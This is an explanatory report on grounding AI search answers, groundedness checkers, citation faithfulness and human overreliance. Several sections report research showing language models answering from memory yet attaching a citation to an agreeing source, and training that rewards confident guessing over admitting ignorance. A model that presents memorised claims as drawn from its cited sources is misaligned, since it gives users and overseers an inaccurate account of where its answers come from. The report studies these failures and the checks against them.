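# Grounding and Checking AI Answers: A Partial Control on Misinformation and Overreliance

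## How AI answers are tied to sources, and what overreliance is

Grounding means making a language model write its answer from supplied or retrieved sources instead of from its training alone. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The most familiar grounded product is probably Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary with cited links that appears above search results. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results.

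Grounding reduces false answers but does not eliminate them, and people may accept the ones that remain. Researchers call this overreliance. The subject therefore needs separate terms for how the technology works and how people respond to its answers.

### Why a language model states falsehoods fluently

A language model that lacks a fact can still produce a plausible sentence stating one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from text about other people.

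Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. Imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Use the model as the judge, counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the training data, and it is small after initial training. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from initial training should state false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors.

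Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards confidence even where the model has little basis for it.

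*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not determine how often a model errs on ordinary questions, where the internal signals could help developers train a model to abstain.

### From a question to a cited answer

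The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system retrieves documents that match the user's question, adds them to the text the model receives, and asks the model to answer from them. A model is unlikely to recall a birthday that appeared only once in its training text, but it can copy that birthday from a retrieved paragraph. Kalai and colleagues still extend their analysis to models that search, because a test that scores blanks at zero rewards guessing when the search returns nothing useful.

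Google's guide for website owners uses the example "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google's systems look the question up in the search index, and the model may run related searches at the same time, such as for the best herbicides for lawns or ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google calls this query fan-out. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, describes the next steps. The system examines the ranked results for relevance and passes snippets from them to the model. The model uses these to write a summary, then cites and links to pages that support it. Google runs checks before the answer appears. It chooses which links to display by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

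In this account the model works from snippets, so it may never receive a warning that appears further down a page. The links also come after the text. An earlier guide, Google's *AI features and your website*, states that the models identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Google calls the linking stage "corroboration", which is accurate because a link chosen this way indicates that a page agrees with a sentence but doesn't show that the sentence came from that page.

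### Four properties of a cited answer

When people call an AI answer "sourced", they conflate four properties, and an answer can have some of them without the others. Suppose the lawn answer includes the sentence "Table salt kills weeds and leaves the grass unharmed", followed by a link.

The sentence carries a citation. The link alone establishes nothing more, since the page behind it could be about patio furniture.

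The sentence is a supported claim if the cited page backs it up. For example, it is supported if the link leads to a gardening blog that recommends salt in the same terms.

The model may have drawn the sentence from the blog, or it may have produced the claim from its training and attached the blog because the wording matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

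The sentence can also be false, as this one is, because salt kills grass too. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the source contains false information.

The real origin of a claim is the hardest of the four to observe. Nelson Liu, a computer scientist who audited four AI search products in 2023, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that it was unclear how often such systems relied on what they had retrieved. Wallat and colleagues tried to find out by taking short phrases that one model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", adding them to other documents without any factual context, and running the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited earlier. Because the phrases were planted, the 57% figure is of little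 use for estimating what share of ordinary citations misstate their origin.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, devised a more direct test. They took an answer containing a checkable value, typically a date, replaced that value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have remembered it from training. In six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could settle came from memory. The rate depends on how far the false date is from the original. For one model, it was 8.2% when the dates were decades apart and 4.6% when they were two to five years apart. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

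Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support check, which did no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages. Their explanation is that the model tends to pick citations that agree with what it has already written. This seems to fit ordinary use better than it fits their experiment, where the swap had removed the original date from every passage, so a better checker could have found a contradiction. It is also unclear how far the rates carry over to the much larger models in current products. Within one model family, the rate rose with size, but the largest model also flagged the planted date in about a quarter of cases, which the smaller ones almost never did.

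Research on model internals also points to shallow matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced the components that determine whether one mid-sized model attaches a citation, and found that they depend heavily on cues such as a name appearing in both the answer and the source.

If the cited page supports a claim, it often matters little whether the model took the claim from that page or from memory, since a reader who opens the page can still judge the claim there. It matters more when sources disagree. A model that answers from memory can cite the one page in five that agrees with it, and the reader never learns about the other four.

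Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, show that a model can score much higher on citing sources than on answering correctly. They gave a small model 7,405 questions that require combining facts from more than one document. It scored 71.6% on citing the documents that contained the needed facts and only 53.5% on the answers themselves. Some of that gap may come from strict scoring, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, but a citation score is evidently still a poor substitute for an accuracy score.

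### Misinformation, trust and reliance

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it. The salt sentence is misinformation even though a source supports it, and even if the blogger believed it and nobody at the search company meant to mislead anyone.

Reliance concerns what a person does with an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, sets out the standard terms. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, as when a reader follows bad advice to salt the lawn. Underreliance is rejecting a right answer, as when a reader dismisses sound advice about mowing height because a machine wrote it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which requires telling them apart. A person who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times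 in ten, but will have overrelied on every error. Raees and Papangelis would call that compliance, and they warn against mistaking it for good judgment.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing over decisions that a person should keep. The narrower sense is easier to score because each answer is either right or wrong, and each person either accepts it or does not.

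Trust is different from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, draws on a long-standing definition of trust as the attitude of expecting a system to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is observable behavior, which trust influences but does not determine. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human teaching staff as more credible than AI but turned to AI more, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks. So if a survey finds that people trust AI answers less, that does not show that they accept fewer wrong ones.

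### Three steps to harm

A false answer does harm only if the system produces it, no check stops it, and a person accepts it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an incident in which a language model invented six case citations, nobody caught them before filing, and lawyers put their names to the court brief that contained them.

Grounding, better source selection, and training that rewards a model for answering "I don't know" all affect how answers are produced. None of these can guarantee that an answer is true, because a source may be wrong and the answer may not match its source.

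Verification is any check of an answer against evidence after the answer is produced and before it is accepted. A groundedness checker, a program that judges whether a claim follows from a given source, can check the answer before it appears. A user can check it by opening the link, and a third party such as a fact-checker can check it too. But a program that only compares the salt sentence with the blog has no basis for flagging it. A user might catch the problem by opening the link and either knowing something about lawns or consulting a second source.

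Warnings, confidence labels and displays of evidence work by influencing whether users accept an answer. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to check important information in more than one place. Such a notice doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and readers who take it seriously may start rejecting good answers too. Microsoft's *Google Search*, a design note on Google's disclaimers, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with users. Common Sense Media objects to making users responsible for checking answers, because this leaves children to evaluate sources while they are still learning how.

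Some controls, such as platform-level ones, work at more than one step. A platform-level control is a measure that the company running an AI product applies to all its users, through the answer pipeline, the interface or its product rules. For example, withholding AI answers on certain medical questions would act at the production step, while a mandatory label would act at the acceptance step.

Harm requires all three steps, so halving the failure rate at one of them halves the harm if the other two rates don't change, but they may. Wallat and colleagues note that citations let users verify an answer and also increase their trust in it. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make a model's output seem expert. Adding a link so that readers can check an answer could therefore lead some of them to think they don't need to.

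People who work on the problem disagree about which controls to rely on most. Some think better grounding and automatic checks can remove most false answers before anyone reads them. Others think some errors will always get through, but that users can catch them if the product makes checking quick and easy. A third group thinks companies must limit what their AI answers, label what it produces and take responsibility for its errors, because users cannot reasonably be expected to do the checking themselves.

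## The view that better grounding and automatic checks can do most of the work

People who want to rely mainly on grounding and automatic checks assume that most readers will never open a source. If so, a link or a warning protects only the minority who act on it, while a check inside the answer pipeline protects everyone, including people who have no idea that the answer might be wrong. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, is concerned with clinical and legal summaries, where a single unsupported sentence can mislead a reader "who has no reason to doubt it".

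Firms that sell grounding tools also say that retrieval alone is not enough. Gloo's *Building Trustworthy Grounded Applications*, a guide for software developers, warns that grounding "narrows the material a model draws from" without checking that the answer is in that material. Gloo says the typical complaint is about a system that retrieved good sources but still produced a fabricated quotation or the title of a nonexistent resource. It tells developers to confirm that a source supports a sentence before any user reads it.

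### Google's version of the argument

Google made the case for the largest product of this kind in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 blog post. It wrote that the summaries are "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results" and concluded that they generally don't make things up as other language-model products might. Google says errors usually occur because the system misread the question, misread the language on a page, or had few good pages to draw on. If that is right, most of the remaining errors are search errors, which Google has decades of experience fixing.

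Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists the controls that follow from this. Google sets a higher bar for sources on topics such as health and money, and withholds the Overview when its systems have low confidence in the answer or when news is changing too fast. For AI Mode, its more conversational search product, Google also changed the model's training to reward statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. This reward could discourage the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. Google still concedes that AI Mode may in rare cases present false information confidently, and that its answers may lean one way if most of the web does.

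The 2024 post also describes the hardest case for this view. Someone asked Google how many rocks to eat. Hardly any serious pages discuss the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the Overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to that site. The answer was absurd, but checking it more carefully against the page would not have helped, because the page supported it. Google responded by limiting satire and user-generated content among the sources and by detecting nonsensical questions that should get no Overview. These fixes change what the system retrieves and when it answers.

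Google's evidence that the approach works is weak. It reported that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature that displays key information from a web page, but gave no accuracy rate. It also reported fewer than one content-policy violation per 7 million unique queries, but that statistic counts harmful or obscene Overviews and doesn't measure accuracy. Outside audits are a better guide to how accurate Overviews are.

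### From retrieved passages to a checked answer

Suppose someone asks how to look after newly sown grass. The system searches, ranks the results and keeps two passages. Passage 1, from a seed supplier, reads: "Water lightly twice a day until the seed germinates, which takes 7 to 21 days." Passage 2, from a gardening club, reads: "Mow for the first time when the grass is 8 cm tall, and never cut off more than a third of its height." The model receives the question and the numbered passages, with an instruction to mark each statement with the passage it rests on. It writes:

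> Water the seed lightly twice a day until it germinates, which takes 5 to 10 days. Mow for the first time when the grass is 8 cm tall, and cut off no more than a third of its height. Feed the lawn a week later.

It marks the watering sentence with passage 1 and the mowing sentence with passage 2, and leaves the feeding sentence unmarked.

A groundedness checker now splits the answer into single claims. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to do this. A language model breaks up each sentence without access to the passages, so that the evidence cannot influence how it words the claims. It must keep every negation, quantity and date, and each claim must make sense alone, so "a week later" becomes "a week after the first mow". The checker then compares each claim with the passages and gives it one of three labels.

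| Claim | What the passages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Water new seed lightly twice a day until it germinates | The same advice, in passage 1 | Supported |
| The seed germinates in 5 to 10 days | "7 to 21 days", in passage 1 | Contradicted |
| Mow for the first time at 8 cm | The same advice, in passage 2 | Supported |
| Cut off no more than a third of the height | The same advice, in passage 2 | Supported |
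| Feed the lawn a week after the first mow | Nothing about feeding | No evidence |

Comparing two short passages is easy, but real systems may retrieve dozens of sentences, and a judge that reads them all at once can miss a small contradiction. Yu and colleagues therefore split the material into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and have a language model judge each claim against each window. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, and otherwise as supported if at least one window supports it. The model then rereads all the material, because the evidence for a claim may be spread across several windows. In their example, the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days follows only from three sentences taken together. In *Deepchecks*, Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) describe their company's commercial product, which instead looks up the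 passages most relevant to each claim, scores how well the claim follows from them, and combines the scores.

Three of the five lawn claims are supported, so the support rate is 60%. If the checker treats each sentence as one claim, the rate falls to 33%, because the wrong germination time makes the whole watering sentence count as unsupported. Two checkers can therefore give the same answer very different scores even if they mark every fact in it the same way.

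The product must then handle the bad claims. Deleting them would leave a shorter, correct answer, but a checker that works sentence by sentence would also delete the good watering advice. The product could change "5 to 10 days" to "7 to 21 days", but it has no replacement for the feeding advice. Flagging the claims keeps all the content but leaves the reader to decide whether to believe them, which people who hold this view would rather avoid. Declining to answer is the safest option for accuracy, but it loses three sound pieces of advice.

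### The checking services on sale

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell parts of this pipeline to other companies. Their services return different outputs, and none compares an answer with anything beyond the text the customer supplies.

The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes an answer and up to 200 passages, and responds in under half a second. It returns the passages that support each claim and a score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the fraction of claims supported. It counts each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for partial truth. In an example with two passages about the film *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film, and the two-sentence answer that contains it scores 0.54. The service doesn't check sentences with no factual content, such as "Here is what I found".

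In another of Google Cloud's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a passage that never mentions 1997, although the other passage gives the exact release date. The answer still scores 0.99. This may be a mistake in the documentation rather than real output, but it illustrates how an answer can score highly even when a citation is wrong.

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes an Amazon Web Services tool that scores each response on whether the source supports it and whether it answers the question. In its example, the source is about capital cities and the question is "What is the capital of Japan?" The reply "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but fails on relevance. The customer sets a minimum for each score, and the service can replace a response that falls below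 either one with a fixed message. The default version lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference. A newer version allows reasoning and conversational phrasing.

AWS pools all the sources before comparing them with the response, so the score doesn't show whether a particular link supports a particular sentence. If the product displays text as the model writes it, a user may also read an entire irrelevant answer before the service flags it. AWS offers a separate product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests answers against rules in a policy the customer maintains.

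The service described in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a fast mode that only labels text grounded or ungrounded, and a slower mode that explains what is wrong. It officially supports only English. A preview feature rewrites ungrounded statements to match the source. For example, if a medical summary gives a patient's name as Kevin but the record has Jane, the service changes it to Jane. At the 2024 launch, the technology news site The Decoder reported Microsoft's caveat that the feature makes text more consistent with its sources but does not guarantee accuracy.

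Anthropic's service adds citations while the model is writing. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the service splits the customer's documents into sentences and returns the model's answer in pieces, each with the exact source text and its location. The software extracts this text from the document, so the quotation can't be invented. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic called the citations "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. But a valid pointer can lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim, and the service returns no score for how well the source supports it. The service also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. When a developer asks it to extract particular facts, Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for each one.

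### How well the checkers do

Most researchers test checkers on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied passages, in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. Bouke ran several checkers on 1,591 sentences from it. The best was a mid-sized language model that judged whether the sources supported each sentence. In random pairs of one supported and one unsupported sentence, it rated the unsupported one as more suspicious 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, reached 83% with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The larger model scored 88% on meeting summaries but 71% on short factual answers, where MiniCheck scored 65%.

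These figures measure how well a checker ranks sentences, but a product also needs a cut-off for deciding what to flag. Yu and colleagues tested performance with a cut-off in place, comparing their own checker with four others on whole answers from two corrected versions of RAGTruth, one with 408 answers and one with 2,675. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an unsupported claim, and recall is the share of answers with an unsupported claim that the checker flags.

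| Checker | Precision, smaller set | Recall, smaller set | Precision, larger set | Recall, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART, GPT-4o mini as judge | 85% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| RT4CHART, GLM-4.7 as judge | 81% | 98% | 66% | 99% |
| Vectara (commercial) | 100% | 27% | 89% | 61% |
| Lettuce | 92% | 23% | 91% | 55% |
| MetaQA | 94% | 22% | 85% | 10% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84% | 14% | 100% | 17% |

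The four rival checkers are rarely wrong when they flag an answer, but on the smaller set they miss about three-quarters or more of the bad ones. RT4CHART with the stronger judge misses almost none, but on the larger set a third of its flags are false alarms. Yu and colleagues designed RT4CHART and had to adapt three of its rivals to the task, so the comparison may somewhat favor RT4CHART. However, neither judge is close to the best models of late 2026, and a company willing to pay for a stronger one could probably improve on both rows.

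Splitting an answer into claims mainly helps locate errors. When Yu and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini to mark the unsupported text in an answer, recall on the smaller set fell only from 72% to 63%, but the score for marking the right words fell from 40% to 8%. Contradictions remain hard to identify as contradictions, and RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini correctly recognized only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source.

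The test's original labels were faulty. When annotators went through the 408 answers again, the number of unsupported passages they marked rose from 86 to 865. A checker that had found the other 779 would have lost points for false alarms. Published RAGTruth scores based on the original labels, apparently including Bouke's, therefore warrant some caution. The larger corrected set may also contain errors, because Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which labels people would review. An error that both the model and the original annotators missed is probably still labeled correct.

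### What a checker costs in good answers

If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 will flag 80 + 90 = 170 claims. Fewer than half of those flags are correct, and 20 unsupported claims get through.

If the product deletes everything flagged, 830 claims remain, and 20 of them are unsupported. The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 2.4%, but 90 sound claims are lost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those 90 claims are. Losing a remark about feeding the lawn hardly matters, but a missing warning about a drug interaction could do more harm than many of the errors the checker removed.

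As the writing model improves, a larger share of the checker's flags are wrong. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported and the checker is the same. It catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 supported claims, so the product deletes about six good claims for every bad one. The precision figures in the table also depend on the share of bad answers in the test set. A test set with many bad answers makes any checker's flags look more reliable than they would be in a product that seldom errs.

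Flagging a whole answer if any claim in it fails, as RT4CHART does, makes false alarms more likely. If each sound claim has a 10% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, an answer made of five sound claims has a 41% chance of being flagged. A product that declines to answer whenever this happens would withhold about two in five such answers.

A company can change the checker's threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. AWS explains that a higher threshold blocks more ungrounded content. It doesn't directly say that more grounded content gets blocked too, though it notes that a threshold of 1 would block everything. These errors also distort measurement, so researchers have to correct for them. In the original example, the checker would give a support rate of 83% when the true rate is 90%.

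### What a checker cannot detect

A checker compares an answer only with the supplied text, so it would pass the gardening blog's advice about salt and flag a true statement that no retrieved page contained. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* states that the model "doesn't check the authenticity" of the text it receives.

Automatic rewriting can make this worse. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate. The model answers 5%, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a right answer with a wrong one and dropped the date that might have alerted the customer. Microsoft advises its customers to keep their sources accurate and recent, which is sound advice for a bank that has its own rate sheet but doesn't help a search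 engine much.

This limit matters much less where the documents are the authority. Yu and colleagues give the example of whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The company's policy document determines the answer, so showing that the document supports a claim comes very close to showing that the claim is true. This view is therefore strongest for customer service, internal manuals and contracts, and weakest for the open web.

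The checker may also miss the same errors as the writing model, since both are often language models trained on similar text. This is clearest when a model checks itself. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question ten times and treats disagreement as a sign of error, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time passes the check. This may partly explain why it caught only 14% and 17% of the bad answers. Language models used as judges also have their own biases. Gerner and colleagues cite research in which models judging search results favored documents near the top of the list.

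Automatic checks also have trouble with answers that the source almost supports. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that an invented name or date can look supported because the words around it match the source. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, found the same pattern with a checker that reads the internal values of the model writing the answer. On questions that need several documents, the checker distinguished sound answers from contradicted ones with a ranking score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance) for one model. The score fell to 0.86 when the source covered the topic but only part of the answer. The researchers made these test cases by altering the evidence, so errors from live products could be easier or harder to catch.

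### Whether citations reflect what the model used

In the experiments with planted dates, models sometimes answered from memory and attached a citation anyway. Even a checker that never erred could not rule this out. *How Do LLMs Cite?* partly explains how it can happen.

The researchers gave a small open model the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. The most revealing swap was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the values at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation. Apparently the model marks the name as one that already appeared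 in the document, and this mark later affects whether it cites.

The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though they should have mattered most if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. The researchers conclude that the decision to cite can be a separate process that runs alongside writing the answer. They studied one model with 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions about single facts, and a larger model working on a longer question may behave differently.

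They also tried to repair the mechanism. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and damping others removed 9 of 13 that should not have been there. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. That is a large relative gain but still a very low rate, though odd formatting may have hidden some correct citations. The repairs change when the model cites a document but don't make it draw its answer from that document.

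Bouke's own detector comes closer to testing influence. It measures how probable a sentence is with all the passages included, then removes them one at a time. If removing a passage makes the sentence much less probable, the sentence presumably depends on it. Three annotators examined the passages that the detector picked out for 120 supported sentences, and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and 82.5% supported it at least partly. However, the probabilities come from a separate model, so the test shows which passages that model would have needed, not which ones the writing model used. LatentAudit examines the writing model itself, measuring how far its internal state is from a numerical summary of the evidence. It was almost as accurate as GPT-4o acting as a judge on medical questions, and takes under a millisecond compared with about five seconds for GPT-4o. But the distance could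 also be small when the model recalls an answer from memory and a document happens to agree with it.

### How the builders reply

Builders treat most of these limits as engineering problems. Google Cloud blames many errors on systems that search only once. If an answer requires three documents from two databases, such a system finds one and guesses the rest. The company has built what it calls Agentic RAG to replace the single search. Jia and colleagues check for accidental matches by retesting each claim after small changes, such as stripping the punctuation or removing the strongest piece of evidence. Real support should survive these changes. The test seems to penalize a true claim that rests on one good page, since removing that page would also remove the claim's support.

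To reduce false alarms, Bouke suggests sending only the flagged sentences to a stronger checker. In the example of 1,000 claims, a second checker with the same error rates but independent errors would review the 170 flagged claims. If the product deletes only the claims that both checkers reject, it deletes 64 unsupported claims and 9 sound ones, instead of 80 and 90, but lets 36 unsupported claims through instead of 20. This is a much better result for most products. However, it depends on the two checkers making different mistakes, which a company has little reason to expect if it runs both on similar models.

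Bouke nevertheless advises against letting a detector like his own block content without human review. A silent filter could suppress correct statements and teach users to stop checking, so he recommends showing a person the flagged sentence and the reason for the flag, and letting them judge. A hospital or law firm can assign someone to do that, but in AI Overviews, which Google says more than a billion people use, the only person available to review a flag is the one who asked the question.

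## The view that users can catch the remaining errors if checking is easy

People who want to rely mainly on users point out that the harm from a mistake depends on the user's plans, which checking software has trouble determining. Someone who asks about grass seed out of curiosity loses nothing if the germination time is wrong, while a contractor who has promised a client a lawn by June could lose the job. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper on tools for double-checking AI output, gives the example of a wrong spreadsheet formula, which hardly matters in a quick exploration but can be catastrophic if a company bases a decision on it.

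Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for their own work (*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, 2026). One researcher noticed that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing". She did check where the paper's data came from, because she was trying to understand the dataset. An automatic filter would have had no basis for treating the two points differently.

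Users also know things that aren't in the retrieved text. Almost any user would reject advice to eat rocks, even if it cited a source.

### When a check is worth making

A person gains from checking an answer when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $50, a check reveals 80% of errors, and checking takes $3 worth of time. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check is worth 0.20 × 0.80 × $50 = $8, so the user should check. If 2% are wrong, a check is worth $0.80, so even a careful user should skip it. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 7.5%.

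Better grounding therefore makes checking less worthwhile, but the user still benefits overall. At a 20% error rate, each answer costs $3 to check plus an average of $2 for the errors the check misses. At a 2% error rate, without checks, each answer costs an average of $1.

Between these rates, however, improving the product can lead people to accept more false answers. At a 20% error rate, a user who checks everything accepts a wrong answer 4% of the time. If better grounding lowers the error rate to 7%, a check is worth only $2.80, so the user stops checking and accepts a wrong answer 7% of the time. Overreliance has increased even though the user acted sensibly and saved money. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that researchers should judge the strategy instead of the outcome, and that relying on an AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than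 the person, even if a particular answer turns out to be wrong.

That defense is weaker when other people bear the loss. Suppose a user is writing a leaflet for a patients' group, and an error would cost the user $50 and the readers $450. At a 2% error rate, a $3 check prevents an expected loss of $8, but only $0.80 of that is the user's, so a user who considers only their own share has no financial reason to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same conflict between a worker and an institution. In its model, a small change in the AI's ability can move a worker abruptly from checking the AI's output to passing it on unchecked.

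An employer can pay people to check, but the price rises as the AI improves. If an employee earns a bonus only when the final answer is right, the bonus must be at least $18.75 to justify the $3 check at a 20% error rate, and $187.50 at 2%. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The cost of more elaborate accuracy-based schemes may grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit. The proof extends work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

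Yin and colleagues suggest planting wrong AI outputs in some tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. With errors planted in 10% of tasks, a bonus of $37.50 would justify the $3 check however accurate the AI is otherwise. This could work for people paid to label data, but a search company can hardly plant false medical advice to keep the public alert. Liability is another way to make people take account of losses to others. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems.

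### Experiments on the cost of checking

The idea comes from engineering. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people supervising machines choose what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Researchers in human-computer interaction later used similar reasoning to explain why, in most experiments, people did not reject wrong AI advice more often when the AI explained itself, and why, in some, explanations increased overreliance. Many had expected explanations to help people reject wrong advice.

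In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that reading the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was generally right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

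The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route rather than written directions like "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more.

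These results support the cost and loss terms in the formula. They don't show what happens as errors become rare, because the AI's accuracy stayed about the same. A route through a wall is also easier to recognize as wrong than most false sentences. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger experiment on a different task that had a similar result. In it, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data, and they corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

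Fok and Weld apply the idea to explanations in general, arguing that an explanation is useful only if it helps a person verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were known, so hindsight may have made the difference between the two groups look clearer than it is.

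Fok and Weld's best case closely resembles a cited answer. A person asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and shows a supporting sentence from a trusted source. The person can verify this at a glance. Comparisons are harder to verify. If an AI says which of three maze exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing the route to that exit won't help much, because the person also needs the routes to the other two. Similarly, a link to a favorable review of one weedkiller doesn't let a reader verify that it is the best one.

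### Whether people watch less closely when errors are rare

When errors are rare, people have less incentive to check for them and may also be less likely to find them when they do check. People searching images for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians reading mammograms missed some cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same cancers when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce it, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

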